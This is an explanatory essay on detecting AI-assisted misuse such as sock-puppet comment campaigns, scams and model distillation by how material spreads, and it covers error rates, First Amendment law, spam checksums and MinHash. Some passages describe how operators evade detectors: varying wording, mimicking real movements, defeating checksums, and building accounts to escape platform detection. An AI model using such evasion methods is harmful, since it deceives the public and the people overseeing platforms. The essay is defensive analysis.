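# Detecting AI misuse by how it spreads: content-neutral metrics of replication and reach

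## Judging AI misuse by its spread instead of its content

Companies that run social networks or AI models can look for misuse in what people post and request, or in how the material spreads. They judge the material mostly with content classifiers, which are models that estimate whether a post, image or prompt breaks a rule or came from an AI. Distribution metrics measure the spread without judging what the material says. They are computed from data such as the number of copies in circulation, the number of sites carrying them and accounts posting them, the times of posting, and the number of views.

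Counts can help detect misuse that isn't visible in any single message. For example, a person who wants to stop a new power line asks a language model for fifty short comments against it, each in the voice of a different local resident, and posts them on a social network from fifty accounts. The comments are polite, differ in wording, and make arguments that real opponents of power lines make. Opposing a power line is lawful, and so is writing with a model's help. The comments are deceptive because one person is posing as fifty residents, but a moderator could read all of them and find nothing to remove, because no comment shows that they share an author.

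OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes a campaign much like this. The operators, who probably worked for a private Chinese technology company with provincial government clients, asked ChatGPT for short English comments on how data centres push up household electricity bills. They posed as Americans of various backgrounds, and a set of probably fake accounts on X posted the comments beside links to genuine news reports. The model refused the same operators' request for personal attacks on Li Ying, a Chinese dissident, but it wrote the electricity comments because their content gave it no reason to refuse.

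OpenAI's evidence for a hidden operator was prompts in Simplified Chinese, connections through VPNs (services that mask a user's location), and an uploaded work report on building accounts that would escape the platforms' detection systems. Some of that evidence is also content, though only the AI company could read it. The case shows how little the comments themselves revealed, but it doesn't prove that counting works.

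### Which misuse depends on quantity

Measures of spread suit only some kinds of misuse. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes seven areas of harm in which the company, which makes the Claude models, disrupted misuse between December 2025 and August 2026. One is weapons development, where a single conversation may do the damage, so counting copies or accounts would be of little use. But influence operations, fraud and the copying of models usually need volume to succeed. So do mass-produced posts that fill a platform to earn advertising money, and spam, which platforms often define by its bulk.

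The early messages in a fraud can look harmless. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a scam, probably based in Cambodia, that used ChatGPT to write advertisements for a fake dating agency aimed at Indonesian men. An AI chatbot posing as a receptionist then referred the men to Telegram, where staff pressed them to pay for a series of "tasks". OpenAI estimated that the scam likely had hundreds of victims each month. A classifier has a fair chance of catching the demands for money at the end, but a much smaller chance of catching the advertisements.

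Someone can copy a company's model by sending it a very large number of questions and training another model on the answers. Anthropic calls this illicit distillation. Any one question may be algebra that a student would ask. The copying involves no public posts, but the company can count the questions and the accounts that send them.

### What a content classifier has to work with

An AI company can use a classifier to examine the user's request and the model's draft answer, then block the answer or mark the account for review. A platform receives only the finished post. It can check the post against its rules on content such as threats and hate speech, or try to tell whether an AI wrote it.

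Detecting AI authorship has two weaknesses as a remedy for the fifty comments. First, the accuracy of existing methods remains contested, as *Measuring Changes Caused by Generative Artificial Intelligence* (Lai, Nimmo and colleagues, 2025) reports. The methods it lists are classifiers, human judgement and marks of origin such as watermarks. Second, and more seriously, even a perfect detector would flag the impostor together with the many genuine residents who use a model to translate or tidy what they want to say.

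### Five quantities and who can measure them

**Replication** is the number of copies or near copies of an item in circulation. For the fifty comments, it is low if only identical wording counts, and it rises as the definition of a near copy loosens. OpenAI found looser near copies on X, where accounts posted variations of the same false claim that ChatGPT had leaked their data.

**Cross-posting breadth** is the number of separate sites, groups or channels on which an item appears. The power-line comments appear on one network, so their breadth is small. In August 2026 OpenAI reported on an operation, very likely Russian, whose comments appeared on Substack, Telegram, X, Facebook and LinkedIn. Despite this breadth, its audiences were relatively small.

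**Account fan-out** is the number of accounts run by one operator, which may be a person, a company or an AI agent. This measure identifies the fifty comments as misuse, but it is hard to calculate because we must first work out which accounts belong to the same operator. The number can be very large. *Researchers Say Propaganda Doesn't Have to Persuade to Work* (Jackson and Hendrix, 2026) mentions a network of 200,000 accounts that X took down.

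**Timing** matters when accounts act at the same moments more often than their activity levels predict (synchrony), since busy accounts sometimes coincide by chance. OpenAI watched two groups of accounts on X, one spreading the false claim about leaked ChatGPT data and the other criticising American tariffs and technology policy. Accounts from both groups quoted the same post, by an unrelated user, within a few hours of each other. This would mean nothing for a popular post, but OpenAI checked every account that had quoted this one, and all of them looked fake.

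**Reach** is the number of people who see an item or the number of views it gets. The volume of content does not determine its reach; Lai and colleagues call the relation between the two "complex and nonlinear". OpenAI reported that some posts one operator generated in a single batch drew tens of thousands of views while others drew almost none, and attributed the difference mainly to the popularity of the accounts that posted them. Reach is also a poor measure of influence. In *Production, Persuasion, and Power*, DiResta (2026) accepts that AI can increase the quantity and quality of foreign campaigns but leaves open whether they change public opinion.

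No single party holds the data for all five.

| Quantity | The platform | The AI company | Outside researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replication | Every post on its own service | The texts its own model wrote | Public posts they manage to collect |
| Cross-posting breadth | Its own groups and channels | Little, unless operators mention where they post | Public pages on several sites |
| Account fan-out | Login, device and network records | The same records for its own customers | Inference from public behaviour |
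| Timing | The time of every action, including logins | The time of every request | Time stamps on public posts |
| Reach | Views, including silent ones | Nothing once the text has left | Public counters and whatever platforms release |

An AI company can see one customer generate fifty comments but may never learn where they were posted, while the platform hosts the fifty accounts without knowing that the texts share a source. OpenAI could connect the two because it had the original texts and searched for them on X. When an operator runs a model on private machines, no company has a record of the texts being generated.

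People outside the platforms have the least information. In *Actors, Behaviors, Content* (2019), Camille François, then at the network-analysis firm Graphika, called the imbalance "immense" and pointed out that some platforms' terms of service forbid the data collection that independent detection requires. Alexandre Alaphilippe of the research group EU DisinfoLab complained in Brookings' *Adding a ‘D’ to the ABC disinformation framework* that researchers depend on figures that platforms choose to release and few can verify. He had reason to distrust such figures because Facebook had once inflated its counts of video views.

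### How to read an error rate

Suppose the social network in the power-line case has 10,000 genuine accounts besides the operator's 50. (A genuine account acts for its apparent owner and belongs to no hidden campaign.) A detector flags 240 accounts, of which 40 are the operator's and 200 are genuine.

The **false-positive rate** is the share of genuine accounts that the detector wrongly flags, here 200 in 10,000, or 2 per cent. **Precision** is the share of flagged accounts involved in misuse, here 40 in 240, or about 17 per cent. So the detector leaves 98 per cent of genuine accounts alone, but five out of six accounts it flags are genuine. A company that publishes only the false-positive rate will therefore look much better than one that publishes only precision.

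The gap arises because misuse is rare. If the network had 5,000 fake accounts instead of fifty, the same detector would catch 4,000 of them and flag the same 200 genuine ones, giving a precision of 95 per cent. Researchers often test detectors on collections in which fake accounts make up a large share, and the precision they measure will not carry over to a network where one account in two hundred is fake.

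Many detectors give each account a score and flag those above a chosen threshold. **ROC-AUC** measures how well the scores separate misuse from genuine cases, whatever the threshold. It is the chance that a random misuse case scores higher than a random genuine one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1.0 is perfect. If three fake accounts score 9, 7 and 4 and three genuine ones score 6, 3 and 1, the fake account scores higher in eight of the nine fake-genuine pairs, so the ROC-AUC is about 0.89.

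A detector can have a high ROC-AUC even when most of the people it flags are innocent. The detector with 200 innocent accounts on its list also has a ROC-AUC of 0.89, if its only scores are "flag" and "no flag" and ties count as half.

### From "coordinated inauthentic behaviour" to AI swarms

Platforms began judging accounts by their behaviour before they had to worry about language models. On 31 July 2018 Alex Stamos, then Facebook's chief security officer, announced the removal of 32 Pages and accounts for "coordinated inauthentic behavior". The announcement, which Facebook (2018) republished that November, did not say who was behind them. The phrase was unfamiliar, so Nathaniel Gleicher, the company's head of cybersecurity policy, recorded a video explaining it, which Gleicher (2018) introduced with a list of the removals so far. A month later, Gleicher (2019) wrote in *Removing Coordinated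 Inauthentic Behavior from Russia* that Facebook was removing Russian networks "based on their behavior, not the content they post", a phrase the company would repeat in its announcements.

In September 2019, François placed the approach within a wider scheme that divided disinformation into manipulative actors, deceptive behaviour and harmful content. She observed that the American public worried about actors, the technology industry policed behaviour, and governments wanted to regulate content. In her account, deceptive behaviour lets a few people appear to have the impact of many, as in the case of the fifty comments.

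She did not think the three could be neatly separated in practice. When Facebook removed 200 pages, groups and accounts in the Philippines in March 2019, it cited only behaviour, but later analysis found hate speech and doctored photographs of politicians in the same material. She also did not regard judging behaviour as the safe option for free speech. Behavioural detection resembles spam filtering, which companies do out of public view, and she wanted much closer scrutiny when it removed political speech, including a way for people to appeal mistaken removals. Alaphilippe later proposed adding a D, for distribution, to her "ABC", because recommendation systems and paid advertising also help determine how far a campaign spreads.

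Facebook published its fullest defence of its rule, *How We Respond to Inauthentic Behavior on Our Platforms*, in October 2019. Gleicher (2019) argued that most of what manipulation campaigns share is not provably false and would be acceptable political speech from authentic users, and that the offence is hiding who is speaking or faking popularity. Facebook's parent company, Meta, now defines coordinated inauthentic behaviour in *Inauthentic Behavior* as a sophisticated form of deception in which false identities are central and the operators use adversarial methods to evade detection or appear authentic. Meta has dropped an earlier condition that the operators "primarily seek to manipulate public debate", and says that it applies the rule "agnostic of content or ideology".

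Both the old and the new wording define a violation by deception about identity. A distribution metric can show that fifty accounts act alike, but not that their owners are lying about who they are, so a platform that enforces this rule based on a metric has to infer the deception from the pattern.

Academic researchers borrowed the concept from Meta's rules and inherited that difficulty. *Navigating Coordination and Inauthentic Behaviour* (Giglietto, Graham and Righetti, 2026) traces the borrowing and warns that false positives can silence activism. *Beyond Disinformation* (Malkamäki, Balinhas and colleagues, 2026) notes that people often act alike without any plan, for example when a news event prompts many of them to post on the same topic. It suggests treating coordination as one piece of evidence among several and asking separately whether the participants conceal what they are doing.

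Schroeder, Cha and colleagues propose the most ambitious version of the idea in *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, published in *Science* in January 2026. They define a malicious swarm as a set of AI-controlled agents that keep lasting identities and memories, pursue a common aim while varying tone and content, adapt to the responses they get, need little human oversight and can work across platforms. As a first line of defence, they propose detectors, subject to public audits, that continuously scan live traffic for coordination too unlikely to be chance. The detectors would look at provenance and coordination "rather than the semantic content of speech", so no central authority would have to judge what is true.

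Schroeder and colleagues propose many other measures alongside the detectors. Platforms would promptly disclose when they flag an account, publish audited figures on bot traffic, and discount fake engagement when they rank posts or share revenue. Users could switch on an "AI shield" that labels or hides posts likely to come from a swarm. Researchers would test the detectors against simulated swarms, and an "AI Influence Observatory", a network of universities, non-governmental organisations and international bodies, would pool the evidence. Advertising markets and app stores could enforce compliance by dropping platforms that fail to comply, although Schroeder and colleagues also warn that governments could use badly designed mandates against platforms they dislike.

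The article argues that such detectors should exist but gives no error rates for them. It acknowledges that real grassroots movements also come in bursts, and that some of their members may openly use AI tools to overcome a language barrier or a lack of time. Attackers can also train a swarm to reproduce the statistical patterns of a real movement. Swarms by definition vary their wording and posting rhythm, which already weakens the signal that the detectors are meant to find.

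Whether distribution metrics improve on content classifiers therefore depends on which genuine people they flag, which operators evade them and what resources that takes, and whether their mistakes cause one side of a debate to lose more genuine accounts than the other.

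## What makes a metric content-neutral

People who judge accounts by their behaviour often defend the method by saying it leaves opinions alone. This claim could mean four different things, and a detector can satisfy one without satisfying the others.

A metric is content-blind if a computer can calculate it without reading the material. One example is the hours at which fifty accounts posted. A rule is content-neutral if it applies in the same way whatever the subject or opinion, even if someone has to read the posts to apply it. For example, a platform that removes every text with more than a hundred copies has to compare texts, but it treats recipes and manifestos the same way.

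Viewpoint neutrality in the rule is weaker than content neutrality, because a rule that treats opposed opinions alike may still single out a subject. If a social network allowed each user one post a day about a planned power line, opponents and supporters of the line would face the same limit, while people posting about other subjects would face none. A rule is viewpoint-neutral in its effects when genuine opponents and genuine supporters are equally likely to be wrongly flagged. This depends on how the two groups behave, so nobody can establish it by reading the rule.

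### What the computer has to read

| Metric | What the computer processes | Content-blind? |
|---|---|---|
| Timing | Account numbers and time stamps | Yes |
| Account fan-out | Login, device and network records | Yes, if the platform has these records |
| Reach | View counts | Yes |
| Exact copies | Characters | No |
| Near copies by wording | Words and their overlap | No |
| Near copies by meaning | A model's estimate of what each text means | No |

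Whether cross-posting breadth is content-neutral depends on how copies are counted, since someone must first decide that posts on two sites are the same item. Account fan-out is content-neutral only when a platform measures it from its own records. Outside researchers who lack those records may compare writing styles instead, which requires reading the posts.

Views can be counted without examining a post's content, but the content still affects the post's reach. People click on what interests them, and ranking systems often promote posts because of what they contain.

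A computer can count exact copies by turning each text into a short fingerprint and looking for matches. This does not involve the meaning of the text, and neither do simple methods for finding near copies. The comments "The line will raise our bills" and "The line will lower our bills" together contain seven different words and share five, an overlap of 71 per cent. A third comment, "Our electricity will cost more if they build it", shares only two of thirteen words with the first, or 15 per cent. A rule that treats any overlap above 70 per cent as a near copy would group the two comments that disagree and miss the two that agree. The rule is therefore poor at detecting paraphrase, but it is content-neutral because the side a comment takes does not affect the result.

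Operators who use language models to vary their wording push detectors to compare texts by meaning. A model converts each text into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Ideally, the first and third comments would get similar lists. A rule against fifty posts with the same meaning, whatever that meaning is, remains content-neutral as written, but whether it is applied evenly now depends on how the model represents the posts. If the model makes fine distinctions among arguments for the power line but lumps together arguments against it, posts from opponents who make different points will look like copies of one another.

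### Hard cases

Suppose that 500 members of a trade union post "No cuts to night buses" within an hour, and that an operator later posts the same slogan from 500 fake accounts, also within an hour. A rule that flags any text posted 500 times in an hour would flag both campaigns. The rule is content-neutral because it would treat a slogan in favour of the cuts the same way, but it wrongly flags the 500 union members.

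Login records might separate the campaigns, since the members own 500 phones and the operator may have only a handful of machines. But members who post from the union's office would share a network, and some real campaigns do coordinate closely. Daphne Keller, a former Google lawyer, argues in her 2021 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, *Amplification and Its Discontents*, that deciding what counts as authentic may unavoidably involve value judgements in cases such as boycotts, petition drives and hashtag campaigns like #MeToo. People who use a neutral count still have to make those judgements when they decide what the count means.

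If a platform runs its copy counter only on subjects its staff have picked, such as vaccines and immigration, the counter itself is still neutral, but the rule as a whole is no longer content-neutral, because the subject of a post decides whether the counter runs. The rule may still be viewpoint-neutral if the list covers both sides of each debate, but the search terms used to find posts can favor one side. A search for "electricity bills" would probably collect more opponents of the power line, and one for "clean energy" more supporters.

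A threshold can be chosen to target one side even when the published rule mentions no subject or opinion. Suppose groups against the line circulate template messages that about 80 members copy, while groups in favour manage about 40. An official who has seen these figures sets the limit at 50 copies to silence the opponents. A different official might have picked 50 for an unrelated reason before collecting any data, and the same people would have lost their posts. Only the second official's rule is neutral, though both rules have the same wording. A platform that wants outsiders to believe it is neutral would do well to publish its thresholds before it runs the detector.

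### The American legal test

US courts have dealt with similar cases under the First Amendment. A law that restricts speech because of its content faces strict scrutiny, so the government must prove that the law is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. A content-neutral law faces only intermediate scrutiny, which requires it to be narrowly tailored to a significant interest and to leave people other ways to communicate. The classification usually decides the case. Frischmann and Benesch (2023), in *Friction-in-Design Regulation as 21st Century Time, Place, and Manner Restriction*, cite the legal scholar Leslie Kendrick's observation that almost all laws fail strict scrutiny and almost all pass intermediate scrutiny.

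In *Ward v. Rock Against Racism* (1989), the Supreme Court upheld a New York rule that made performers at public concerts use the city's sound system and technician. The city wanted to control the volume, which it could justify without reference to what anyone played. The Court added that such a rule need not be the least restrictive option, and that it remains neutral even if it happens to burden some speakers or messages more than others.

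*Reed v. Town of Gilbert* (2015) made neutrality harder to achieve. An Arizona town restricted signs giving directions to events, such as a church's services, more tightly than political or ideological signs. Town officials said the rule was meant to protect aesthetics and traffic safety, and lower courts accepted that explanation, but the Supreme Court struck the rule down. As Frischmann and Benesch explain the Court's test, a law that draws distinctions by topic is content-based even if its purpose is innocent, and a law that mentions no topic is still content-based if its purpose is to restrict particular content. If a government imposed the copy counter with the hand-picked list of subjects, the counter would fail the first part of the test. The limit of 50 would fail the second part if someone could prove the motive of the official who set it.

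*Reed* left it unclear whether a rule is content-based whenever officials must read a message to apply it. In *City of Austin v. Reagan National Advertising* (2022), the Court considered Austin's stricter rules for signs that advertise something located elsewhere. An inspector has to read a sign to know whether those rules apply. Justice Sonia Sotomayor called it "too extreme" to conclude that this made them content-based, in an opinion excerpted in Ballotpedia's *City of Austin, Texas v. Reagan National Advertising of Texas, Inc*. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Refining Reed*, the Court reasoned that the message mattered only because it revealed where the sign was relative to what it advertised.

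Copy-counting fits this reasoning well, since the text of a post matters only because it reveals which other posts match it. Matching posts by meaning fits less well, because the match then depends on the substance of the message. Three justices dissented in *City of Austin* and would have kept closer to *Reed*, so even the argument for copy-counting is open to dispute. According to the *Supreme Court Report* from NAAG, the association of state attorneys general, the majority said that lawmakers can't escape strict scrutiny by replacing a subject with a stand-in that produces the same result. A special limit on posts that link to one campaign's petition would probably count as such a stand-in. The Court also sent the case back so that lower courts could look for an improper purpose.

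The Court applied intermediate scrutiny again in *TikTok v. Garland* (2025), when it upheld a law requiring the Chinese company ByteDance to sell TikTok or see it banned in the United States. According to the Federalist Society's summary, the justices found the law content-neutral, even though it singled out one platform by name, because it was aimed at China's access to the data of 170 million Americans, regardless of what those users said. The justices asked readers to interpret the decision narrowly, but it supports the idea that a law can target who controls a service without targeting speech.

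The Ninth Circuit's September 2025 ruling in *NetChoice, LLC v. Bonta* comes closer to distribution metrics. The court considered California's rules on social media for minors. One default setting let only a minor's connections see the minor's posts. The judges found this limit on reach "agnostic as to content", and it survived intermediate scrutiny. Another default stopped platforms from showing minors how many likes a post had received. The judges held that a like count is itself a message, so a ban on displaying it is content-based, and the ban failed strict scrutiny. A government may therefore find it easier to limit how far posts travel than to control what a platform tells users about a post's numbers. The distinction could matter for laws that require platforms to label suspected bots, although the court didn't consider such labels.

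In March 2026, the same court reversed much of an injunction against another California law on children's use of the internet. According to EPIC's *Ninth Circuit Deals Another Blow to Big Tech’s Campaign for Broad Immunity* (2026), the decision concerned how much evidence a challenger needs to attack a whole law at once. It did not change the definition of content neutrality.

### California's election-deepfake laws

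California tried to regulate AI-made election material based on its content with AB 2839, which let anyone who received "materially deceptive" audio or video about an election sue for damages. Christopher Kohls, who had used an AI-generated voice to parody Kamala Harris, challenged the law together with other satirists. Judge John Mendez of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California struck it down in *Kohls v. Bonta* (2025).

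Mendez found that the law discriminated in three respects. It covered particular subjects, such as candidates, election officials and voting machines. It discriminated by viewpoint, because it punished a deepfake likely to harm a candidate's prospects but permitted one that flattered the candidate. It also gave candidates and broadcasters easier terms than people like Kohls. California compared its law to the long-accepted rules against defamation and fraud, but Mendez replied that those rules require more than a likelihood of harm. He accepted that the state had a compelling interest in fair elections, but the law failed because the state had less restrictive means of protecting them.

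A companion law, AB 2655, required large platforms to act against deceptive election content. The court blocked it for a different reason. The *Order and Final Judgment and Permanent Injunction as to AB 2655* (2025) rests on Section 230, the federal statute that shields platforms from liability for what their users post, so it leaves open whether the law violated the First Amendment. California appealed in September 2025, and the two sides were still filing briefs in March 2026, according to *Kohls v. Bonta* (2024), the case history kept by Kohls's lawyers at the Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute.

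A law against running fifty accounts under false names would avoid Mendez's objections about subject and viewpoint, but it would do nothing about a video like the one Kohls made, which one known person published with a parody label. Deepfake laws and limits on fake accounts address different harms, so a legislature can't replace the first with the second just because the second is easier to defend in court.

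### Companies are free to discriminate

All these limits bind only governments. When the conservative commentator Dennis Prager argued that YouTube had violated the First Amendment by disfavouring his videos, the Ninth Circuit rejected the claim because YouTube isn't part of the state. Keller concludes more generally that private companies may host speech without giving it reach, while lawmakers, with narrow exceptions, may restrict neither speech nor its reach. A platform could count copies of only one political side's posts without violating the First Amendment. Meta says it enforces its rule without regard to ideology, but this is a company policy that Meta can change.

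Companies also have their own speech rights, which they can use to challenge a law that tells them how to rank posts. The strength of that defence may depend on the ranking system. The Ninth Circuit thought an algorithm was more likely to be expressive the more it carries out human editorial decisions, and probably not expressive if it responds only to users' behaviour. A government that ordered a platform to limit mass-copied posts could therefore face objections from both the platform and the people who posted them.

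### Should the law treat reach like noise?

Frischmann and Benesch want governments to use more content-neutral rules online. They propose "friction-in-design" regulation, which would require platforms to slow certain actions or add steps to them. They see such rules as the modern equivalent of time, place and manner restrictions, such as bans on using megaphones at three in the morning. They observe that most of the classic cases were about reach. In *Ward*, the complaint was that the music carried to people who didn't want to hear it. They argue that because attention and space are limited online, as they are in a park, the state may regulate competition for them as long as it ignores what people say.

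They test the idea on deliberately extreme examples, such as delaying all international internet traffic by five seconds, or delaying messages between strangers longer than messages between friends. They argue that both would be content-neutral because neither depends on what a message says. They concede that the traffic delay might still fail intermediate scrutiny, since a government would have to explain why it chose five seconds and not two. A more practical example is a limit, modelled on WhatsApp's, that takes effect after a message has been forwarded a set number of times. A warning that appears only on sensitive videos wouldn't be content-neutral, because someone has to judge the video first.

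They are confident about the courts, but acknowledge that Ellen Goodman, another legal scholar, doubted whether even the content-agnostic measures in a 2022 Senate bill would survive a First Amendment challenge. They also admit in a footnote that designers have often used neutral-looking architecture to discriminate, and answer that regulators can and should write content-neutral friction rules. That answers the objection that a rule might be disguised discrimination, but doesn't address the problem of a genuinely neutral rule that burdens one group more than others.

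Keller concentrates on that second problem. She is sceptical of most proposals to regulate amplification, meaning the features that spread posts beyond basic hosting. The Supreme Court held in *United States v. Playboy* that content-based burdens on speech must meet the same standard as content-based bans, so a content-based law must meet that standard even if it only limits reach. That leaves content-neutral rules, and she considers a "circuit breaker" that would cap how many times a platform shows any item, or how much its audience can grow per hour. She thinks it might be constitutional and might help when clearly illegal material is spreading fast.

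But Keller doubts that a circuit breaker's impact would be neutral. Sudden spikes of interest are typical of breaking news, so a cap would have severely limited the spread of the videos of the deaths of Philando Castile and George Floyd. Limits on growth also favour people who already have an audience. Under one rule she discusses, which would cap follower growth at 10 per cent a day, an activist with 100 followers could gain ten in a day, while a broadcaster with a million could gain 100,000. When the Supreme Court upheld a ban on sound trucks in 1949, a dissenting justice warned that such rules favour people with access to newspapers and other established media. The majority was not persuaded, and Keller suspects that objections to a circuit breaker would also fail.

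Keller disagrees with Frischmann and Benesch less about the law than about how much a rule's neutrality settles. Keller has the stronger case on the effects. Better drafting can remove a hidden purpose from a circuit breaker, but a rule triggered by sudden popularity will still mainly affect whatever suddenly becomes popular. She prefers privacy and competition laws that would give users more control over what platforms show them.

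### The French combination

France's December 2018 law against the manipulation of information requires proof about both content and spread. In the months before a national vote, a judge can order a platform to stop the spread of a claim, and must rule within 48 hours. The claim has to be inaccurate or misleading and likely to distort the vote, and someone must be spreading it deliberately, on a massive scale and by artificial or automated means. Before the law took effect, France's Constitutional Council added that the falsity must be obvious and objectively provable, so the law doesn't cover opinions, parody or mere exaggeration.

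The test requires both conditions, so it doesn't cover people who meet only one. The union members may spread their slogan widely, but a demand about night buses isn't a false statement of fact. Someone who repeats a false rumour to a few friends isn't covered either, because the spread is neither massive nor automated. The conditions proved hard to meet in practice. In 2019 two Communist politicians asked a Paris court to make Twitter remove a post in which the interior minister, Christophe Castaner, said that protesters had attacked a hospital. The court refused. It found the post exaggerated but connected to real events, and saw no proof of artificial or automated mass spread.

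A similar American law would probably count as content-based because it would apply only to false claims about elections. The condition about spread would narrow the law without changing that classification. The French test also misses much of the misuse that distribution metrics can find. Fifty fake residents who argue that a power line will spoil the view are stating an opinion, which the test doesn't cover under the Constitutional Council's reading, even during an election campaign.

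### From a neutral rule to unequal errors

The case for distribution metrics as a protection for free speech can be set out in steps:

1. The metric uses only counts, times, account records and matches between texts.
2. None of these inputs records which opinion a post expresses.
3. Two groups of accounts with the same pattern therefore get the same score, whatever their opinions.
4. A rule that flags every score above a fixed threshold therefore can't favour an opinion.

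The opening steps of the argument hold for time stamps, login records and counts of copies matched by wording. They are less secure when posts are matched by meaning, because the match then depends on what a post says. The hard cases showed that the last step also requires that the platform apply the rule to every subject and that nobody chose the threshold because of whom it would catch. If both conditions are met, the conclusion is sound as a claim about the rule.

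But "favour" can also mean that one side loses more genuine accounts. The argument rules this out only if we also assume that genuine people on both sides produce the suspicious pattern equally often. Suppose 5,000 genuine users oppose the power line and 5,000 support it. A residents' association sends the opponents a template message, and 400 of them post it within the same hour. The supporters mostly write their own comments, and only 50 match that closely. A detector that flags matching posts will then wrongly flag 8 per cent of opponents and 1 per cent of supporters, even though its calculation doesn't use anyone's opinion.

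Under American law, the government could probably impose such a rule despite the gap, because *Ward* allows incidental burdens that fall unevenly. A platform could close the gap by setting a higher threshold for opponents than for supporters, but the rule would no longer be neutral, because the platform would have to work out which side each user is on and treat the two sides differently. A better approach is to look for a pattern that genuine users on both sides rarely produce. Login records that trace fifty accounts to one machine may come close, although the union office shows that they can also mislead. Posting a campaign's template message is a much worse signal, because ordinary supporters do it whenever a campaign asks them to.

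## Replication and cross-posting breadth: counting copies and the places they appear

Email administrators dealt with mass-produced messages long before social networks did, and they came to define spam partly by its quantity. Spamhaus, which publishes lists of spam sources for mail providers to block, defines spam as email that is both unsolicited and bulk. A message is unsolicited if the recipient hasn't given verifiable permission for it, and bulk if it is one of a larger set of messages with substantively identical content. Spamhaus treats a job enquiry from a stranger and a subscriber newsletter as normal email, because each meets only one of these conditions.

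Whether a message is spam does not depend on its subject. Spamhaus calls spam "an issue about consent, not content", so a begging letter or the offer of a free lunch is spam if someone sends it in bulk without permission. Spamhaus complains that legislators who try to regulate spam's content run into free-speech problems because they have misunderstood the issue. The University of Oregon's *The working definition of spam* describes the definition as deliberately content-neutral, since spam can be political or religious as well as commercial. No fixed number of recipients makes a message bulk, although two is the minimum.

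### How mail servers count copies without judging them

A mail server that receives one copy of a message can't tell whether a million other people received it too. The Distributed Checksum Clearinghouse (DCC) lets mail servers find out by pooling their counts. Vernon Schryver had been matching similar messages on a company firewall since 1997, and his firm began writing the software in 2000, as he recounts in Rhyolite Software's *Distributed Checksum Clearinghouses*. According to the manual, the Distributed Checksum Clearinghouse's *DCC(8)*, the system works like this:

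1. The recipient's mail server calculates several checksums from the message. A checksum is a short string of characters, and the same text always produces the same one.
2. The mail server sends the checksums to a DCC server, along with the number of people the message is addressed to.
3. The DCC server adds that number to its running total for each checksum and sends back the new totals. DCC servers also exchange the checksums of bulk mail with one another, so the totals cover many organisations.
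4. The mail server compares the totals with a threshold that its own administrator has chosen.
5. If a total is above the threshold and the sender isn't on a local list of wanted bulk senders, the mail server can log, discard or reject the message.

Suppose a message has already reached 300 people at a university and 40 at a company when one copy arrives at a small firm. The firm's server reports one recipient and receives the updated total, 341. If the server's threshold is 100, it rejects the message, even though the firm received only one copy.

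According to Debian's copy of the documentation, the DCC server receives only checksums, and the text can't be reconstructed from them. But someone who already has a message can calculate its checksum and test whether a system that uses DCC has received it. An AI company and a social network could use a similar arrangement to learn which generated texts had been posted, without giving each other everything their users wrote. This would work only while the posts stayed close to the generated wording.

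Spammers can defeat a simple checksum by adding each recipient's name or a few random characters. Rhyolite Software therefore relies mainly on "fuzzy" checksums, which ignore the parts of a message that tend to vary, and has revised them several times as spam has changed. According to Rhyolite's *Distributed Checksum Clearinghouse (DCC) Frequently Answered Questions*, these checksums ignore many personal greetings and much of the random text, but the program can't calculate them for very short messages. That would be a serious limitation in detecting the fifty power-line comments, which may be only a sentence long.

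### Why wanted mail needs a whitelist

When users ask how to stop DCC's false positives, Rhyolite Software tells them they are probably not seeing any. DCC is meant to detect bulk mail, and the messages they complain about usually are bulk. A mailing list differs from spam only in that its readers asked for it, which a count of copies can't show. Order confirmations have the same problem, as do the automatic replies that some internet providers have sent by the million to people who report spam.

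Each organisation therefore keeps a whitelist of bulk senders whose mail it wants, and individual users can have their own. Maintaining the list takes some care because spammers can forge the sender's address. The numerical address of the sending machine is much harder to forge, but it is of little use when the mail has come through a relay. An administrator who doesn't want to keep a whitelist can instead treat a high count as one piece of evidence in a wider spam score.

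A subscriber who loses a newsletter would still call it a mistake. Rhyolite Software's estimate of how well DCC works leaves out such mistakes because it assumes that everything flagged is spam. In the company's example, 80 per cent of all mail is spam and DCC flags 70 per cent of all mail, so DCC catches 88 per cent of spam. If newsletters and receipts made up 10 of those 70 percentage points, DCC would have caught 60 of the 80 points of spam, or 75 per cent.

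The whitelist also protects DCC from false reports. An angry recipient can claim that a single message went to a million people, but this doesn't worry Rhyolite Software because users should already have whitelisted the bulk senders they want. A social network that counted copies would be easier to abuse. Someone who disliked a residents' association could repost its members' comments from fake accounts until the count passed the limit, and readers would have no whitelist to exempt the originals.

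Consumer Reports' *Digital Harassment* considers another idea borrowed from email, which the journalist Sarah Jeong explored in 2015. Suspected abuse would go into a separate folder, where the target could review or ignore it. Software would fill the folder by detecting abusive content rather than counting copies. But a platform could also put mass-copied posts in such a folder, so that people could still read any that were wrongly flagged.

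### When are two items copies?

Every count of copies depends on how alike two items must be to count as the same. The strictest test is an exact hash match. A hash is a checksum that changes completely if a single character changes. It is fast to compute, and two different files almost never share one. If fifty accounts post the same hundred-word paragraph, they almost certainly took it from one source. A matching five-word slogan is weaker evidence, because people can write it independently. Exact matching is easy to evade, since adding a comma changes the hash.

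Shingles tolerate small edits. A three-word shingle is any run of three consecutive words, so a ten-word sentence has eight of them. Take two comments that differ only in the fifth word:

- The new power line threatens every farm in our valley.
- The new power line endangers every farm in our valley.

Three of the eight shingles in each comment contain the fifth word, and the other five are the same in both. Together the comments have 8 + 8 − 5 = 11 distinct shingles. **Jaccard similarity** is the number of shared shingles divided by the number of distinct ones, here 5/11, or about 0.45. A full paraphrase, such as "Nobody who grows food around here is safe from these pylons", shares no shingles with either comment, so its similarity to both is zero.

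Text length strongly affects the similarity score. Changing one word in the middle of a hundred-word comment also changes three shingles, but the two versions still share 95 of their 101 distinct shingles, for a similarity of 0.94. A threshold that works well for news articles may therefore miss short, lightly edited comments on social media.

Comparing the shingles of every pair of posts would take too long, since a million posts form about 500 billion pairs. MinHash, which the computer scientist Andrei Broder developed in the 1990s to find duplicate web pages, makes the job manageable. The computer uses the same rule for all texts to give every shingle a random-looking number, then keeps only the smallest number from each text. Each of the 11 shingles in the example is equally likely to have the smallest number. If one of the five shared shingles has it, both comments keep the same number.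 Otherwise they keep different ones. The chance of a match is therefore 5/11, which equals the Jaccard similarity.

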